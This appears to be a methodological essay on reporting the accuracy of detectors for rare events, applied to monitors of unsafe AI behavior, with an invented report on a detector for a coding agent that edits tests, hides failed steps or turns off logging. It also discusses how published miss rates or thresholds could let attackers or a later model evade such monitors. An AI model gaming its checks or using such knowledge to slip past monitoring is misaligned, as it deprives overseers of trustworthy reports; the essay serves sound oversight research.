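Huang and colleagues, who tested one detector on three pools of dates, propose seven rules for datasets made up of whatever a detector flagged, such as the transcripts AI developers collect to study how their model misbehaves. Under one rule, researchers must measure precision in the pool where they use the detector or derive it from the precision formula, and may not reuse a precision from a pool with a different prevalence.

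Another rule, from Huang and colleagues, requires a report to state five quantities: the prevalence, the TPR, the FPR, the share of the dataset that is false alarms, and the average size of the false alarms relative to the real events. In the data they analyzed, 473 of 781 flagged dates (61%) were false alarms. Prices moved 59% as much on these dates as around real announcements, so the false alarms had 48% of the weight in an average that weights dates by the size of the move.

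False alarms in a dataset can inflate a measured effect as well as dilute it, so the estimate is not always conservative, though people often assume it is. On the same price data, false alarms lowered one measure of how quickly prices respond to announcements from 0.79 to 0.48 basis points after five seconds, but raised another from 0.068 to 0.082. The second measure divides by the average size of the later price move, which the false alarms also reduce. A developer studying flagged transcripts could have the same problem with any measure that divides by an average over all of them.

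Huang and colleagues also recommend calculating how often a detector would flag pure noise. Their own detector flagged 36% of random price movements, even though its threshold was nominally ten standard deviations. This happened because it compared a two-minute move with the standard deviation of a one-second move. Over two minutes, the threshold was only 10 / √120, or about 0.9, standard deviations. A threshold's numerical value can therefore be very misleading when reported without its FPR.

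The second proposal, from Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, concerns fraudsters who impersonate someone on a video or voice call. It would treat a whole interaction as one item, and an attack as stopped only if the victim doesn't do what the attacker wanted. A correct warning after the victim has sent the money would not count. The distinction between detecting an attack and stopping it also matters for a monitor meant to stop an AI agent before it deletes a file.

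An evaluation report should state the share of attacks stopped, the share of legitimate interactions that proceed without unnecessary interruption, and the precision at several base rates. For example, a defense that stops 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate interactions through has a precision of 47.6% if 1% of interactions are attacks, 8.3% if 0.1% are, and 0.9% if 0.01% are. If a defense stops the same share of attacks but interrupts only 0.1% of legitimate interactions, its precision is 47.4% when 0.1% of interactions are attacks.

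Ho and colleagues add that researchers should measure the rate of interruptions on the deployment's ordinary traffic, or adjust it to match that traffic, because deliberately difficult examples would make it look too high. They suggest reporting separate figures where base rates differ, such as for requests for money and routine calls. They also want a comparison with no defense, since some attacks fail anyway. Similarly, a safety monitor may prevent little additional harm by flagging requests the model would have refused.

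The proposal by Ho and colleagues is conceptual, and its numbers are hypothetical. They also choose the operating point by the share of attacks stopped, which seems unsuitable for rare events because it makes the threshold depend on the cases. With only 30 cases, a TPR of 90% puts the threshold at or just below the fourth-lowest case score, and one unusual case could shift the FPR a lot. Fixing the FPR and reporting the resulting TPR is safer.

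### A list for detectors of unsafe AI behavior

The table combines the standards and proposals into one list. Requirements marked "Inferred" are not in any of the sources named in the last column. They follow from errors people have made, or could easily make, with detectors of rare events.

| What to report | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case, and the unit of analysis | Combining a TPR per transcript with an FPR per step | Case: STARD 2015, TRIPOD+AI. Unit: Ho and colleagues |
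| Origin of cases and controls, matching variables and sampling fractions | Taking the FPR of matched controls for the FPR in the population | Origin: STARD 2015, TRIPOD+AI. The rest: inferred |
| Counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correctly passed controls | Giving only a summary figure that nobody can convert to another prevalence | STARD 2015 |
| TPR at an FPR fixed in advance | Picking the threshold that looks best on the test data | Stating whether the threshold was fixed in advance: STARD 2015. Fixing the FPR: inferred |
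| How researchers set the threshold, and on which data | Expecting a threshold from curated prompts to have the same FPR on real ones | Method: STARD 2015, TRIPOD+AI. Data: inferred |
| FPR on real traffic | Underestimating false alarms because the benchmark's controls are too easy | Ho and colleagues; in general terms, PROBAST+AI |
| Results for each type of behavior | Hiding a type that the detector nearly always misses behind a good average | Inferred from the items on subgroups in TRIPOD+AI and severity in STARD 2015 |
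| Confidence intervals that allow for items from the same source | Treating no false alarms as an FPR of zero, or 60 versions of one prompt as 60 tests | Intervals: STARD 2015, TRIPOD+AI. Shared sources: inferred |
| Precision over a range of prevalence | Quoting the precision from a sample full of cases | Ho and colleagues |
| Expected alarms and hours of review | Installing a detector whose flags nobody has time to check | Inferred |
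| Items that nobody verified or that reviewers couldn't classify | Dropping the hardest items, or counting undiscovered cases as controls | STARD 2015 |
| How researchers separated training and test data | Rewarding a detector for recognizing items it has seen | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI |
| Versions of the detector and of the model it monitors | Relying on old error rates after an update | Detector: STARD 2015, TRIPOD+AI. Monitored model: inferred |

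Fixing the FPR in advance matters most when the test set is small. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold after seeing the results exaggerates a test's performance, especially with few subjects. Suppose a detector's scores are random, so its true balanced accuracy is 50%. If a researcher tests it on 30 cases and 30 controls and then picks the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, that accuracy will average 57%. With 300 of each, it will average about 52%.

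Pavlou and colleagues recommend putting results that are neither positive nor negative in a third category in the table of counts and scoring each one as an error. A language model used as a monitor sometimes refuses to answer or replies in the wrong format. Counting these replies in the same way would stop a developer from improving a monitor's error rates by leaving out the transcripts it couldn't handle.

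The description of a case should also include who or what assigned the labels. If the detector's own output influenced them, its agreement with itself raises its measured accuracy, a problem Pavlou and colleagues call incorporation bias. This could easily happen if a developer uses one language model both to label the transcripts and to monitor them.

### A model report

Suppose a developer has a coding agent that sometimes interferes with the checks on its own work, and a detector for this interference. All the details below are invented.

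| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and unit | The agent edits a test to make it pass, hides a failed step or turns off logging without permission. One item is a whole transcript. |
| Cases | 200 transcripts from 40 staged scenarios with five runs each. Their share of all real cases is unknown. |
| Controls | 3,000 transcripts drawn at random from September's 1,000,000, a sampling fraction of 0.3%. No matching. |
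| Counts | 160 hits, 40 misses, 15 false alarms, 2,985 controls passed |
| Operating point | TPR 80%, FPR 0.5% on real traffic. The developer set a target FPR of 0.5% before the test. |
| Threshold | The score that 10 of 2,000 random transcripts from August exceeded |
| TPR by type | Editing tests, 78 of 80. Hiding a failed step, 57 of 70. Turning off logging, 25 of 50. |
| 95% intervals | TPR 71% to 87%, assuming a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario. FPR 0.28% to 0.82%. |
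| Unverified items | Reviewers read the 15 flagged controls and couldn't classify two, which count as false alarms. Nobody read the 2,985 unflagged ones. |
| Separation of data | No scenario, customer or code repository appears in both the training and the test data. |
| Versions | Detector 2.1, tested on coding model 5.0. The developer will repeat the test after any update to either. |

The reviewers confirmed no real case among the 15 flagged transcripts from September. If one transcript in 1,000 were a case, they would still find none about 9% of the time, so the prevalence could be that high or much lower. The developer therefore reports precision at three prevalence values. The workload rows assume 1,000,000 transcripts a month and five minutes to review each flag.

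| | Balanced test | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99.4% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| Precision if the FPR is 0.28% | 99.7% | 22% | 2.8% | 0.28% |
| Precision if the FPR is 0.82% | 99.0% | 8.9% | 0.97% | 0.10% |
| Cases caught per month | – | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| Cases missed per month | – | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms per month | – | 4,995 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
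| Hours of review per month | – | 483 | 423 | 417 |
| Hours of review per case caught | – | 0.6 | 5.3 | 52 |

A company could truthfully advertise this detector as having 99.4% precision on a balanced test. The other columns show that the service needs two or three full-time reviewers whatever the prevalence. These reviewers find a case about every 36 minutes when the prevalence is one in 1,000, but need more than a week to find one when it is one in 100,000.

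The entries also show where more work would help. The overall TPR is 80%, but the detector misses half the transcripts in which the agent turned off logging. All the cases are staged, so the TPR for natural ones could be lower. For half the flags to be right at a prevalence of one in 10,000, the FPR would have to fall to 0.008% with the TPR unchanged. Showing that would take about 37,500 controls with no false alarms, more than 12 times as many controls as in this test.

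### If nobody knows the prevalence

Developers who don't know how often their model misbehaves have good reason not to publish a single figure as the service's precision. They can still report the TPR, the FPR and a table like the one above, and they can estimate the review load quite well without knowing the prevalence.

Often the decision whether to use a detector is the same across the whole range of prevalences. The invented detector raises about 6, 62 or 625 false alarms per hit at the three prevalences. A developer willing to review 1,000 harmless transcripts to find one more case should use it at all three, while one who would review at most five shouldn't use it at any of them.

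The objection is stronger for a developer whose limit is 100, because the detector is then worth using at one case in 10,000 but not at one in 100,000. Distinguishing those prevalences with a random sample would mean reading tens of thousands of transcripts. Running the detector for a month and reviewing every flag would take less work. At a TPR of 80%, the reviewers would find about 80 cases at the higher prevalence and 8 at the lower one. The developer could then replace the range with the precision measured in use.

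A range of base rates can also mislead if it is chosen to flatter the detector. In the example from Ho and colleagues, if the range stopped at a base rate of 1%, the lowest precision the reader would see is 47.6%, when it could be 0.9%. The range should extend down to the lowest base rate that anyone considers plausible, and the report should give a reason for each end.

### If publication helps people evade the detector

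A report should state the detector's TPR and FPR, how the developer chose the threshold, and on which data. Readers don't need the threshold's value, and publishing it is risky if the detector is open-source or returns its scores to users. Someone who can see the scores could rewrite a harmful prompt until it scores just below the threshold. An attacker learns little from knowing that a detector flags 0.5% of harmless transcripts.

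The results by type are more sensitive. Anyone who reads that the invented detector misses half the attempts to turn off logging knows which attack to try. A later model could in principle learn the same thing if the report became part of its training data. For detectors that face deliberate attackers, it seems reasonable to publish the overall figures and the number of types with a low TPR, and to give the details only to auditors and customers who agree to keep them confidential. The drawback is that outsiders can't check the withheld details.

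Secrecy also can't protect a detector for long if attackers can keep trying new prompts and see which ones fail. Ho and colleagues expect attackers to adapt once they learn what a system checks for, and recommend testing a fixed defense against new attacks. A TPR that holds up when attackers know how the detector works is more useful to a buyer than a higher one that depends on attackers not knowing.

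### If the aim is only to rank detectors

Researchers don't need real prevalences to tell which of two detectors is better if both operate at the same FPR and the benchmark's cases and controls are typical. The detector with the higher TPR then has the higher precision at every prevalence. A balanced benchmark also ranks two detectors correctly if one has both a higher TPR and a lower FPR.

On a balanced sample, for example, the two price detectors that Huang and colleagues simulated would have precisions of about 73% and 99.7%. These figures rank the detectors correctly, but a reader might think the worse one was usable, even though about 19 in 20 of its flags would be wrong at a prevalence of 2%.

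A matched sample can rank two detectors wrongly when one catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. A hypothetical rival to the invented detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. On 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, the rival makes 100 errors and the invented detector makes 205, so the rival looks clearly better. In a month with 1,000,000 transcripts and a prevalence of one in 1,000, the rival catches 150 more cases but raises about 45,000 more false alarms, or 300 for each extra case. At a prevalence of one in 100,000, it raises about 30,000 more false alarms for each extra case.

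Whether the rival is better therefore depends on the prevalence and on how bad a miss is, and neither can be inferred from its lead on the balanced benchmark. The researchers could avoid the problem by setting both detectors to an FPR of 0.5% and comparing their TPRs. A balanced benchmark would work for this comparison if it had enough controls, but with 1,000 controls, each threshold would depend on only about five false alarms.
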